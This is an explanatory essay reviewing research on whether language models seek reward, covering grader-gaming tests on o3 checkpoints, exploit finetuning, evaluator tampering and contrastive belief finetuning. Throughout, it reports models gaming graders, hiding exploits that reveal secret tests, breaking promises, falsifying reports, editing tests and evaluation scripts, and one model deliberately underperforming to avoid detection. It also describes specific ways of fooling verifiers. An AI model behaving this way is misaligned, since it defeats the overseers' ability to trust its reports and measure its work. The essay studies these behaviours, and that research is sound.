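An agent that presses to protect its present goals, as in Quintin Pope's remark, is harder to tell apart from one that values reward. Both would prefer the reward button to the sham, the first because only the reward button can be used to change it. Making the robot choose between pressing and tidying removes part of this motive. If it could hold the button down while it tidied, the reward would strengthen its tidying, but if it presses instead of tidying, the reward strengthens pressing. The robot might still want to keep others from using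 the button, so the experimenter could add a lock that disables it for everybody. A robot that wants only to protect its goals should be willing to use the lock, even though doing so brings no reward.

*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, which followed the study by Højmark and colleagues, suggests a more direct control. Researchers would change what a model believes about the grader's power over its long-term goals and see whether its behaviour changes. For the robot, this would mean convincing half of the copies that the supervisor can no longer alter them. If those copies stop pressing, the others were probably pressing to protect their goals, although a robot that cares only about the number in the weight update would also stop. This control is still a proposal, and the list says that all the original study's results fit both kinds of motive. The control also requires the agent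 to believe what it is told. OpenAI notes that models can be suspicious of claims placed in their context, and a model may recognise the whole arrangement as a test.

Refusals are harder to interpret. An agent that fully understands the button may refuse to press it because, as *Reward is not the optimization target* argues, being rewarded for the press would change what it wants. Counting this refusal as a "no" is correct, since the agent doesn't value reward above everything else. But the refusal depends partly on what the agent believes about training. Comparing copies that know their weights are frozen with copies that know training is on would show how much that belief matters.

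An agent that values reward may still refuse to press the button because it expects a penalty. Suppose the button gives 10 points, and the robot thinks there is a 10% chance that the supervisor will notice and take away 100. The expected gain is $10 - 0.1 \times 100 = 0$, so the robot has no reason to press. The experimenter can test for this by removing the camera or by showing the robot that presses have no further consequences. If the robot starts pressing once the risk is gone, its earlier refusals were not evidence that it preferred tidying.

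No control seems able to rule out the patient version of this motive. A robot that expects years of reward from its job might turn down 10 points now because it believes, whatever the experimenter tells it, that it will be switched off if it is caught pressing. Similarly, a commenter on Turner's later essay, *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, thinks that many people would stimulate their own reward directly if it worked reliably, and that they avoid drugs largely because drugs are a bad way to get reward in the long run. On this view, the fact that people avoid drugs is not evidence against reward being what they want.

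A refusal can also come from a poorly designed test. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their method many times to get reliable results, and they say that if a new model gave a null result, it would be unclear whether the model was not reward-seeking or the set-up was wrong. The competence check reduces this problem for the button but doesn't remove it, because the robot could pass the check and still fail to think of the button while dealing with rubbish.

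Finally, reward may be a secondary value, as Turner expected for generally intelligent agents. To control for this, the experimenter can vary how much the robot must leave undone to get reward. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the robot presses in 78% of trials when doing so leaves one bottle out of the bin, in 30% when it leaves half the room untidy, and in 5% when it leaves the whole room untidy. It values reward more than putting one bottle in the bin, but less than tidying the room. Testing only the one-bottle choice would have made this robot look like a reward optimizer, and testing only the whole-room choice would have made it look uninterested in reward. The result is therefore a curve of how often the robot presses against how much it leaves undone, and the experimenter has to say in advance which part of the curve the prediction concerns.

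### Turner's two forecast questions

Turner still predicts that reinforcement learning will not "spontaneously" turn a system into a reward optimizer, and the later essay turns this into two forecast questions with written criteria. The first resolves yes if a peer-reviewed paper, a technical report from a major AI lab or a credible replication demonstrates such a system. Given a clear choice between doing the task and getting more reward signal, but not both, the system must choose the reward signal more than 70% of the time across diverse tasks. The behaviour must come from standard reinforcement learning, which excludes systems told to maximize reward or trained on demonstrations of doing so. The system must also try to influence the reward signal itself, for example by changing the reward function or a stored value, or by deceiving the process that assigns reward. Finding an unintended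 way to complete the task does not count.

The second question is about where the behaviour came from. It resolves yes if the first does and somebody also shows that stories about AI did not cause the behaviour. Turner would accept a replication in a model that has never read about AI. He would also accept evidence that the behaviour persists after stereotypes about badly behaved AI are removed by a method that earlier work has shown to be reliable, or a credible analysis that traces the behaviour to reinforcement learning alone.

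The robot that pressed in 78% of 200 trials would meet the 70% threshold, because the confidence interval for its rate is about 72% to 84%. If it had pressed in 74% of trials, the interval would include 70%, and the experimenter would need more trials. Either way, results from one room would not meet the requirement for diverse tasks.

The criteria don't require that the system had never tampered before, and this matters a great deal for what a "yes" would mean. A robot that had learned to press reward buttons in many rooms, and had earned reward each time, could meet all the conditions of the first question out of habit. If it had trained from scratch, it would also never have read about AI, so the second question could resolve yes too. A result from a tampering opportunity the system had never tried would be much stronger evidence about what it values.

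Neither question seems to have resolved as of late 2026. Anthropic trained a language model on a curriculum that led from mild specification gaming towards reward tampering, but the result falls far short of the threshold. By Turner's count, the model changed its reward function in 8 of 33,000 trials, or about 0.02%. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of such experiments, adds that the curriculum was artificial and its conditions may not arise naturally.

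Højmark and colleagues report a figure above 70%. A late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 model broke a promise 87% of the time after training on documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task. It did so in order to finish the task and did nothing to the reward signal, so the result doesn't address the first question.

The small agents in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* and *Satisfied, Not Solving* interfered with their reward after ordinary reinforcement learning. But the first study tested tampering on only one task and the second on two, which is not a diverse set. Neither study gave agents a clear choice between getting the reward without doing the task and doing the task without getting the reward.

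A case in the comments on Turner's essay shows that the third condition could be hard to apply. A model told to minimise a function's running time had overwritten the timer so that it returned zero. One commenter thought this looked much more like interfering with reward than like specification gaming. Another replied that the timer is an input to the reward function, like a camera, and not part of the function itself. Turner's wording includes deceiving the process that assigns reward, so a forecaster could reasonably count this case, but no one can judge a 70% rate from a single incident.

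In the same discussion, one commenter doubted that o3 would short-circuit its reward if it could, and thought it wanted to "solve the task", at least in certain coding contexts. But another found it quite plausible that AIs care about the literal reward. A withheld-button trial on a model like o3 would test both views.

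## What the nearest tests on language models have found

Researchers have run several experiments on language models that resemble the withheld-button trial. How closely each experiment matches the trial depends on whether the model had ever used the available way of getting reward, whether using it interferes with the process that produces or records the reward, and whether using it means leaving the task undone.

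### Odd numbers for reward

Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, who also worked on the study by Højmark and colleagues, built the simplest of these tests for *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* (2026). The model has to produce an even number, but a stray note in the prompt indicates that odd numbers are rewarded. The "gaming rate" is how often the model gives an odd number.

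Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the released version of OpenAI's o3 with two checkpoints, one from early and one from late in a stretch of reinforcement learning that aimed only at capabilities and came before any safety training. Over that stretch, the model remarked more often that it was being tested for alignment. They first took this to mean that it wanted to know whether a scenario was real. But the model would often identify a test correctly, reason at length, and choose the misaligned action anyway, and in almost every environment it seemed to be thinking about the grader. When the prompt asks for a number, the model doesn't have to consider whether a scenario is real, and the experimenters can change the prompt one line at a time.

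The late checkpoint followed the note more often than the early one or the released model. It might have done so just because the note was there, since a note in such a short prompt looks as if it is meant to be used. To check this, Schoen and Nitishinskaya renamed the reward field. The model did not follow the note when the field was called a cost, a loss or an evaluation. When it was called a score or a grade, the model followed the note more often as training went on.

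Renaming the field works partly like a sham button, because the note looks the same but means something else. "Cost" is an imperfect sham because a cost is something to avoid, so a model that follows any note promising something good would also ignore a note about cost, whether or not it cares about reward in particular. A neutral name would be a better sham, and of the three names only "evaluation" is close to neutral.

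Rewording the instructions changed the gaming rate considerably, but the late checkpoint always had the highest rate of the three models. The order of the models is therefore better evidence than any single rate. In another variant, the note was written in Brainfuck, a hard-to-read programming language made of strings of punctuation marks. The late checkpoint decoded the note by reasoning alone and then followed it. This shows that the model will follow a note even when it is hard to read, although a coded message in a prompt also looks like a puzzle that somebody wants solved.

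The late checkpoint sometimes followed the note even after the experimenters added statements that doing so would be misaligned, and then increasingly emphatic and specific instructions not to. This makes it less likely that the model was simply confused about which number the user wanted. But following the note only sometimes falls far short of the reliable preference in Turner's definition of a reward optimizer.

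Threats didn't stop the model from following the note either. One version of the prompt said that a certain percentage of responses would be checked for compliance with the user's instructions. The percentage affected the model's behaviour somewhat, but the model sometimes followed the note even when it was almost certain to be caught. Another version warned that a human would read the reasoning behind any response that broke the instructions. The late checkpoint still followed the note in some cases, often after reasoning that the warning was a bluff. Schoen and Nitishinskaya caution that telling a model in the prompt that odd numbers lead to shutdown doesn't ensure that it will act as if that were true. The model repeatedly considers every plausible reading of the prompt, and the test measures which reading a checkpoint leans towards.

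### How far the number test is from the ideal

The number test does well on the criterion of harm to the task, because following the note means failing to do what the user asked. But the task is so simple that a model could easily mistake the note for the real instruction, and commenters on the experiment disagree about what motivated the model.

The test does not involve reward tampering, because answering with an odd number does not change the grader. If the note is accurate, the model has only given an answer that the grader rewards. The tidying robot's equivalent would be a card on the wall saying that the supervisor likes to see cushions on the sofa.

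It is harder to say whether the opportunity was untried. OpenAI reports that the rate of successful reward hacking it observed stayed very low across all the training environments in this part of the run, so the model probably had little practice at cheating successfully. But a very low rate over a long run can still add up to many rewarded episodes. Ordinary training may also have taught the model to look for information about grading. If a coding task states which tests the program must pass, a model can legitimately earn reward by reading the requirements and meeting them. Following a note about reward could be the same habit, applied where it conflicts with the user's request.

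Weaker instruction-following could also explain some of the late checkpoint's extra odd numbers. Højmark and colleagues found that this checkpoint did worse than the early one on IFEval, a standard test of instruction-following that has nothing to do with graders. But this can't explain all of the extra odd numbers, because a model that was merely careless about instructions should also have given odd numbers when the field was called a cost.

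The finding that the late checkpoint games more holds when the number prompt is reworded, but it does not extend to tests that look quite different. Højmark and colleagues ran five further tests on the same two checkpoints, covering a version of the number task, coding style, conflicts between documents in a workspace, a hidden grading script, and direct questions about whose approval the model cares about. Each checkpoint scored higher on two of the tests, and they tied on the other.

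Højmark and colleagues think that reward-seeking grew during the run and that the late checkpoint's long reasoning about what a test requires hides this growth. This is one reason they preferred to change the model's beliefs by contrastive finetuning. They accept that these results fit either view.

The released model's lower gaming rate is also ambiguous, because safety training had very different effects in different settings. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model records values that exceed a required limit and can falsify the logs to avoid penalties. Between the late checkpoint and the released o3, misaligned actions in this test fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and reasoning about oversight and grading fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. In another test, with an impossible coding task, such reasoning fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. OpenAI says the model in the first test may have learned to act well for the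 right reasons, or to stop writing down its thoughts about the grader. The same uncertainty applies to a model that stops giving odd numbers.

### Looking for the grading script

Of those five tests, the one with a hidden grading script gives the model more to do. The model works on a programming exercise in a sandbox, an isolated computer workspace, where a file called grader.py determines its score. Only some versions of the prompt hint at where the file is. In one transcript, which Højmark and colleagues describe as cherry-picked, the model finds and reads the file, which checks for a particular way of handling text, and adds that handling to its program, although the exercise doesn't call for it.

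Højmark and colleagues also counted how often each checkpoint searched for grading material when it could run commands. Across this test and the one with conflicting documents, each checkpoint did so in roughly a quarter to a third of its 507 transcripts, and the late checkpoint did it more often. The count includes transcripts in which the model came across the grading file while exploring and then opened it. They point out that a search doesn't by itself show that a model intends to cheat.

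In Højmark and colleagues' wider set of tests for reward-seeking, the two checkpoints wrote about satisfying a grader in 30–32% of transcripts, and their final actions seemed aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Another language model, which the researchers describe as noisy, assigned these labels. The figures suggest that concern with the grader was common in these settings, but they are too imprecise to rank the checkpoints.

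The late checkpoint had already searched for graders during training, since OpenAI found that this behaviour increased over the course of the run. Reading the script is also not tampering, and is similar to the tidying robot reading the supervisor's checklist. Adding an unnecessary pattern to a working program barely interferes with the task, so a model that cared mainly about the exercise and only slightly about the grader might do it too. The set-up would be much closer to the withheld button if the model could rewrite grader.py, knew that doing so would raise its score, and had time to rewrite it or write the program but not both.

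### Exploits kept out of finetuning

Outside researchers can't check what o3 practised during training. In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI avoided part of this problem by choosing the practice tasks itself. The study uses about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own flawed verifier, a program that checks submitted code but can be fooled in that way. A secure verifier checks the same code properly, so a submission that passes the flawed verifier but fails the secure one has probably exploited the flaw.

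The exploits vary widely in difficulty. One of the easiest is to put a certain string of characters in a comment. In one of the hardest, the verifier passes its test inputs to the submitted code before computing the correct answers from them, so the code can change the inputs to ones with known answers. Hints in the problem descriptions, disguised as specifications, logs or error messages, make it possible in principle to work out the exploit.

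EleutherAI first tried to get models to hack through reinforcement learning, mainly using Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion weights. The researchers varied the mix of exploits and the training settings, and in some runs let the model try again after feedback. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all. In one run, the gap between the flawed and secure verifiers' rewards grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. That gap overstates the hacking, because many of the differences came from buggy programs that were not attempts to hack but passed a verifier with too few tests.

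The models did learn to hack when the prompt explicitly told them to look for exploits, but EleutherAI considered this too unlike real training to be useful. The prompt may matter so much because training can reinforce a hack only when the model tries one, and the prompt makes it try far more often. EleutherAI suspects another cause, that Qwen 3 models tend not to generalize hacking from one coding problem to another.

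The researchers then switched to supervised finetuning, which trains a model to reproduce examples. They trained four models on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit, going through the examples ten times, and tested the models on the 13 other types. The smallest model, with 4 billion weights, seemed too weak to study further.

Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, both found about 35% of the held-out exploits when prompted to look for them. Without that prompting, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, while Qwen did so in less than 5%.

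Asking a model to hack is a rough test of whether it can. When asked, both models found about a third of the unfamiliar exploits, so Qwen's low rate when nobody asked can't be explained simply by lesser ability. GPT-OSS hacked about 70% as often unasked as when asked, and Qwen less than 15% as often. These ratios are approximate because a model told to search for exploits may also search harder. The same 371 examples gave both models an ability that carried over to new exploits, but only GPT-OSS showed much tendency to use it unasked.

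EleutherAI also found that finetuning mostly made the models more consistent at exploits they could already find when asked. Exceptions included an exploit that involves replacing mock functionality, which Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B showed some ability to find only after finetuning. Overall, finetuning seems to have changed how readily the models hacked more than what they knew.

EleutherAI's finetuning did not include the held-out exploits, but Qwen and GPT-OSS may already have encountered them in their developers' training. The difference between the two models must come from something other than the 371 finetuning examples, and the models' earlier training is an obvious candidate.

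Only some of the exploits interfere with the reward process. Satisfying a badly written verifier by putting a string in a comment is specification gaming. Changing the inputs from which the verifier computes its answers is closer to tampering, because it corrupts information that the reward depends on. A test of whether models value reward would need separate rates for the two kinds, because a model might use the first freely and never use the second.

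A successful hack leaves the coding problem unsolved, but an honest solution would also have passed the flawed verifier. The model therefore never had to choose between solving the problem without reward and getting reward without solving it. GPT-OSS may have hacked because it couldn't solve a problem or because hacking was less work. A model might hack for either reason even if it would choose solving the problem over getting reward when it could have only one.

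The finetuning also taught the models to hack by imitation, without any reward, so their hacks on new problems could be a continuation of the style of the examples. GPT-OSS had learned something more general than a set of separate habits, like the robot that went from a button, a pedal and a cord to an unfamiliar keypad. It might have learned to pass the verifier by any means, or to look for flaws in whatever code it is given.

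A habit of this kind can appear even where there is nothing to gain. Redwood Research trained a larger version of GPT-OSS by reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where it learned to pass the unit tests by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues later finetuned this model on invented documents and asked it simple questions about them in a chat. In 23 of 96 samples from one such check, it gave no usable answer. It typically tried first to look the answer up in a code repository, on the web, or in hidden instructions, although the chat had no repository or search tool. Højmark and colleagues think the model did this because it had learned in training to hunt for information about graders. If a trained behaviour can appear where there is no prospect of reward, its appearance on a new exploit is weak evidence that the model wants reward.

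### Agents that can edit their own evaluation

Turner counted 8 cases of tampering in 33,000 trials in Anthropic's 2024 reward-tampering study, which suggested that language models of that time very rarely tampered even when they could. The rate reported in a more recent experiment is about 2,000 times as high, largely because that experiment measures something different.

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) gave language models three machine-learning tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying images, and judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. For each task, the model could propose edits to a workspace containing a training script, an evaluation script and the data. The system then trained and evaluated the resulting classifier. They asked the model to improve the score and didn't mention tampering. The model could raise the reported score by improving the classifier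 or by changing how the evaluation script computed or reported the score. It could also give the classifier access to the test data during training, which they counted as leakage.

To detect tampering, Atinafu and Cohen checked whether the evaluation script had changed and compared the reported score with one from a trusted copy. Scripted attacks succeeded every time in an unprotected workspace, which confirmed that both routes worked. As a control, they ran 120 episodes with no edits for each combination of model and security setting, and their detectors raised no false alarms.

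The unscripted runs used two small chat models, TinyLlama with 1.1 billion weights and Qwen1.5 with 7 billion. Each model ran under two agent designs, with 40 episodes for each job, for a total of 240 episodes per model in each security setting. The agents tried to tamper with the evaluator in half of the episodes but never tried to use the test data. When the experimenters computed the score outside the workspace, successful tampering fell to zero because edits to the evaluator's script could no longer affect the score. This protection lengthened the typical run by about 25–31%.

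The figure of one half counts as an "attempt" any proposed or applied edit that modifies the evaluation script or otherwise changes how the reported score is computed, so even an edit that tidied up the script's printed output would count. Some of the edits were harmful, because the reported scores tended to exceed the trusted ones by a substantial margin wherever the agents could change the evaluator. Even so, a model asked to improve a score may edit every file it can, including the one that prints the score, without understanding that this defeats the purpose.

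The experiment has no competence check that would show whether the models understood, and there are reasons to doubt that they did. TinyLlama, a very small model, attempted tampering as often as a model with more than six times as many weights. If understanding drove the behaviour, the larger model should probably have attempted it more often. The test data also contained another way to get a higher score, which neither model used. An agent that wanted the highest score by any means it understood would have had reason to use both.

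The rate of exactly one half may also reflect the agent designs. Each of the two designs accounts for half of the episodes, and Atinafu and Cohen give only a combined rate. If one design edited the evaluator every time and the other never did, that rate would be 50% for both models. The result would then depend more on how the designs prompt the model or apply its edits than on what the model pursues. Separate rates for each design would show whether this happened, as would a sham, such as a second script that looks like the evaluator but has no effect on the reported score. Models that edit files indiscriminately should change the sham as often as the evaluator.

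This experiment involves the reward process more directly than the others in this section, because a successful edit changes the program that records the score. But the models weren't trained on that score, so it is more like the figure on the supervisor's display than the number that strengthens the robot's behaviour. Atinafu and Cohen don't discuss how either model was trained, so it isn't clear whether editing an evaluator was new to the models. The models also didn't have to choose between tampering and doing the task, since they could improve the classifier and edit the evaluator in the same episode.

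### Reports from newer models

Most evidence from the strongest recent models comes from incidents in other evaluations, because the models' developers weren't running tests of untried opportunities. Højmark and colleagues cite two cases. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. In its intermediate submissions, the model hid exploits that revealed information about a task's secret tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

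Extracting the secret tests helps a model without changing how it is scored, so this is closer to reading the supervisor's checklist than to pressing the button. The model also doesn't have to give up the task, because knowing the tests can help it write a working program. A high cheating rate in a finished model can't show whether the model was trying something new or repeating what had worked in training.

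In the other case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution than it could have, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It gave up part of its score to avoid being noticed, which a model that simply took the highest score available would not have done. The same caution could lead a model to leave a reward button alone when it thinks somebody might be watching.

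## Changing what a model believes the grader rewards

A model that suspects a reward button is a trap may leave it alone whether or not it values reward. In a study published in July 2026, Højmark and colleagues test for reward-seeking without offering such a button. They change what a model believes its grader rewards, give it an ordinary task, and check whether its behaviour changes to match. They never reward the model for acting on the new belief.

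The tidying robot could drop bottles into the bin neck up or neck down, and its training has never favoured either. The experimenter makes two copies of it. One copy learns that the supervisor gives points for neck up and that the family who live in the house prefer neck down. The other copy learns the reverse. If the first copy drops its bottles neck up and the second drops them neck down, the robot follows the supervisor's scoring. If they do the opposite, it follows the family's preference. If both copies drop bottles the same way, these beliefs don't affect which way the robot drops them.

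### Two copies and two sets of invented documents

The language-model version uses coding style in place of bottles. A Python program can build a list one item at a time with a for-loop, or in one expression with a list comprehension. The researchers also compared single with double quotation marks, and programs that catch errors and carry on with programs that stop at once. Neither option in a pair is more correct than the other, and both turn up in a wide range of coding tasks.

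The test with odd numbers put the grader's preference in the prompt. Here the researchers used synthetic document finetuning instead, because a model might not believe a prompt in which OpenAI's leadership insists on for-loops, or might recognise the statement as part of a test. They wrote a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the belief is true. A language model then split the description into separate facts and expanded these into about 4,600 documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers. In one invented screencast script, solutions that use comprehensions pass 96% of code-quality checks.

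Each set of documents contains about 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words). One copy of the model trains on a set about the grader and a set about an opposing authority, making a single pass through about 20 million tokens. The other copy trains on two sets with the preferences swapped. Both copies train by predicting the next token, as in pretraining, so no grader scores their behaviour.

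The documents describe what each authority prefers but never show an AI acting on those preferences, because the model might imitate the AIs it reads about. The two sets also match in length, number of documents and tone. *Believe It or Not* (2025), the source of the recipe, found that models adopt a belief more readily when the documents agree with each other and assert it directly, and that realism matters much less, so the documents don't have to be very convincing.

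### Why one new belief is not enough

The researchers first taught the model only one authority's preference at a time, but they couldn't tell from the results which authority a model was trying to please. They had trained several versions of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, to please one authority each, so they knew what the test should find. They gave the version that pleased OpenAI's leadership documents about an invented EU law requiring comprehensions. The law should have made little difference if the model cared only about leadership, but it reasoned that leadership would want its code to comply with EU law, and it wrote comprehensions. All the versions changed by roughly the same amount whichever authority the documents described.

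Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer. It may partly be a quirk of the finetuning, but it can also be a sensible inference. A robot that learns only that the supervisor likes bottles neck up may assume that the family does too, and place them that way to please the family. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a summary for OpenAI's alignment blog, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) mention that the documents may also make comprehensions more salient to the model.

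Giving the other authority the opposite preference addresses both problems. If a model has learned that users prefer for-loops, it can't infer from the grader's preference for comprehensions that users want them too. The documents also cover both styles to a similar extent, so neither should be much more salient to the model.

A subtler problem is that graders in the same screencast script treat comprehensions as a sign of expertise in Python, so a model that only wants to write good code might trust the grader over the users. The researchers accept that differences like this between the sets of documents could favour one authority.

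### The gap between the copies

The basic measure is a difference between two rates. Let $f$ be a style such as comprehensions and $\neg f$ its alternative, let $G$ be the grader and $D$ the opposing authority, and let $R$ be the share of answers that use $f$. Then

$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

The first term comes from the copy that believes the grader prefers $f$, and the second from the copy that believes the grader prefers the alternative. In a hypothetical example, if the first copy uses comprehensions in 90% of answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. A negative gap would favour the other authority.

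Percentage points are misleading when a rate is close to 0 or 100%. A model that already uses comprehensions 95% of the time can't rise by more than 5 points, however much it wants to please the grader. The researchers therefore mostly report the gap in log-odds. With $p_1$ for the first of the two rates and $p_2$ for the second, it is

$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

In the invented example this is $2.20 - (-0.85)$, or about 3.0. A rise from 95% to 99% is much larger on this scale than a rise from 50% to 54%, because it multiplies the odds by about five rather than by less than 1.2. If a style appears in every answer or in none, the log-odds are infinite, so the researchers add one imaginary answer with the style and one without it before computing the rate.

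### Trying the method on models with a known aim

With opposing preferences in place, the researchers returned to the versions of gpt-oss-120b that they had each trained to please one authority. To make each version, they put the model in a workspace where the authorities' wishes conflicted and told it to serve one of them. They kept the attempts in which it did so, had the reasoning rewritten to make the preference look like the model's own, and finetuned the model on the result. When asked whom it served, the version trained to please the grader named the grader 99% of the time. The corresponding figures were 94% for leadership and 82% for users.

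On a set of short Python tasks, the gap favoured the authority each of the three versions was trained to please. On comprehensions, the grader-pleaser's gap favoured the grader over users by 81 points. But on three other sets of tasks, the user-pleaser slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that version rather than to the method, because it had learned its role least well and the unmodified model already favoured the grader. Training the user-pleaser did move the gap towards users on all four sets.

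A gap in the grader's favour is weak evidence that a model puts the grader first, since a model trained to put users first can show one too. It is more informative to train two versions of a model on the same documents and then compare them, because any bias in the documents should affect both.

### Later checkpoints of o3 follow the grader more

The researchers made this kind of comparison on four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training, the same run that supplied the early and late checkpoints in the number test. For each checkpoint they trained 36 models, one for every combination of six pairs of authorities, three style choices and two directions. They tested these models on 14 coding evaluations. Ten were alignment scenarios that required some code, such as a program to file an airline's safety report, and the researchers scored only the style of the code.

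Averaged over the 14 evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whichever of the three other authorities opposed it. The estimated probability of growth rounds to 100% for each. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less, although the gap between users and EU law probably grew too.

The trend is less consistent within individual evaluations. It is clear on the short Python tasks, but on a set of ethical dilemmas the gap between the grader and users probably shrank. The near-certainty about the average accounts only for the noise from sampling a limited number of answers. Each rate comes from a single finetuned model, and another finetuning run might have given a different rate. When the researchers repeated one setting five times, the rates stayed within 6 points of each other, but they used a smaller model and an earlier recipe,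 and any two runs shared more than 80% of their documents.

The late checkpoint might also follow the grader more because it recalls the documents better. All four checkpoints identified the grader's preference almost perfectly when asked directly. But the late checkpoint mentioned the invented preferences more often while working on tasks. In the ten alignment scenarios, it mentioned them in about 11% of its longest stretches of reasoning, compared with about 1% for the earliest checkpoint.

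To control for this, the researchers counted only answers whose reasoning recalled at least one preference correctly and none incorrectly, and the gap still grew. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the earliest checkpoint's answers in each of the ten scenarios, and none in several, so for those scenarios the control is much weaker evidence against better memory than one might infer from the headline probability.

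### Keeping or breaking a promise

The researchers also used the method to test how the model chooses between honesty and finishing the task. The model can't complete a coding job without a certain editing tool, and a supervisor will grant the necessary rights only if the model promises never to use that tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, while the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy promised and then used the tool.

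| o3 checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each rate comes from about 300 attempts. If the number was exactly 300, the late checkpoint broke its promise 261 times in one condition and 27 times in the other. With the two imaginary attempts added to each, the log-odds gap is

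$$\ln\frac{262}{40} - \ln\frac{28}{274} \approx 1.88 + 2.28 = 4.16$$

The same calculation gives 0.74 for the early checkpoint. Swapping the beliefs therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 64 in the late checkpoint and by about 2 in the early one.

The late checkpoint had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. Learning that the grader rewards finishing changed little, perhaps because the model already assumed this. Almost all the difference between the copies came from the one that learned the grader rewards honesty. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its starting rate. Højmark and colleagues suspect this is because so much of the text was about honesty.

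The documents described situations much like the test, which probably made them easier to recall. The effect might be weaker in a less similar situation. But it also appeared in a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The gap was again small in the early checkpoint and large in the late one.

### Models that had learned to cheat

If the gap measures concern with the grader, it should be larger in models that have learned to cheat for reward. Redwood Research had trained two such models. One is the version of gpt-oss-120b that learned to edit its test files, and the other is a version of Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K2.5 that learned to do the same.

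On comprehensions in the short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 2 points for the ordinary version and 15 for the cheating version. Redwood noticed during training that its gpt-oss model learned to seek reward faster than Kimi K2.5 and reasoned about it more openly, which fits the larger change.

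A narrow habit of editing test files can't explain these increases, because the documents didn't mention the exploits the models had learned, and choosing a comprehension over a for-loop doesn't involve editing a test. The gpt-oss model had apparently learned something more general about satisfying graders from cheating on tests, and applied it to a preference it had never been rewarded for satisfying. This is stronger evidence than the trend in o3 because the comparison is between the same model with and without one known kind of training. However, it comes from only one trained cheater per model family, and the effect in Kimi was modest.

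### What the finetuning may miss or damage

A model can know an invented fact and still not use it. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026) describes models that answered questions about the invented facts correctly but worked on tasks as if they had never learned them. Lampinen and colleagues found the same gap between knowledge and use with codebooks. On the promise-breaking task, for example, Kimi K2.5 mentioned the invented preferences about error handling in about 1% of its reasoning. If its behaviour doesn't change on that task, that is little evidence about whether it cares what the grader rewards.

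Writing documents that closely resemble the test improves recall. Højmark and Scheurer got the largest improvement by putting the actual test prompts in front of the documents, but in some models this badly damaged their ability to act as chat assistants.

Even when asked directly about the documents, a model can give a misleading answer. After training on both sets of documents, the leadership-pleaser correctly reported the EU law's preference only 27% of the time. When Højmark and colleagues trained it on the EU documents alone, it was right every time, so the documents were clear enough. In 18% of its answers after training on both sets, the model recalled both preferences correctly, reasoned about what leadership would like to hear, and gave leadership's preference as the EU's. A model's motives can therefore distort its answers when an experimenter tries to check its understanding before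 testing those motives.

The finetuning can also change more than the belief. The leadership-pleaser and the other two versions acted for their chosen authority in about 70% of trials before the document training, but in only 37–46% afterwards. The cheating version of gpt-oss-120b edited test files in 2% of trials afterwards, no more often than the ordinary model, though it still passed a deliberately impossible test more often by writing a special case into its program. The researchers are therefore measuring a somewhat altered model and drawing conclusions about the original. Højmark and Scheurer also report that 2–10% of gpt-oss-120b's outputs could trail off into nonsense after such training, and that its scores on general ability tests fell.

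Other researchers have found side effects more directly related to cheating. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable and useful. The model seemed to accept this, even when the researchers argued with it. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding problems it could pass by cheating. In such training, telling a model in its prompt that cheating is acceptable had kept it from becoming more broadly misaligned, but the document-trained models became misaligned anyway. They scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without the documents or the prompt.

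Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create new associations but struggle to override existing ones. The belief that a grader rewards a certain style of quotation marks is probably new to a model. The belief that a grader rewards honesty over finishing the task is more likely to conflict with what o3 had experienced. Yet that belief changed the late checkpoint's behaviour most, so resistance to it can't have been strong. More seriously, the Llama model had already become more willing to disrupt a monitoring system before any reinforcement learning. Documents about graders could likewise make a model more or less honest for reasons unrelated to whether it values the grader's reward.

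The method also takes a lot of training, with 36 finetuned models per checkpoint. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe any statement placed inside a special tag in its prompt. On simple questions, their version of the 8-billion-weight model Qwen3-8B acted 86% of the time on new false statements without citing the prompt as its source, up from 9% before training. It also kept more of its ability to tell real things from invented ones than models finetuned in the usual way. But it abandoned its beliefs more easily when challenged, and early attempts to use the technique in alignment audits failed.

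None of the o3 checkpoints had gone through safety training, so the results show what capabilities training can produce, not how the released o3 behaves. Safety training might make a model care less about the grader. Or it might teach the model that graders reward honesty, and the model would then behave better for as long as it believed that.

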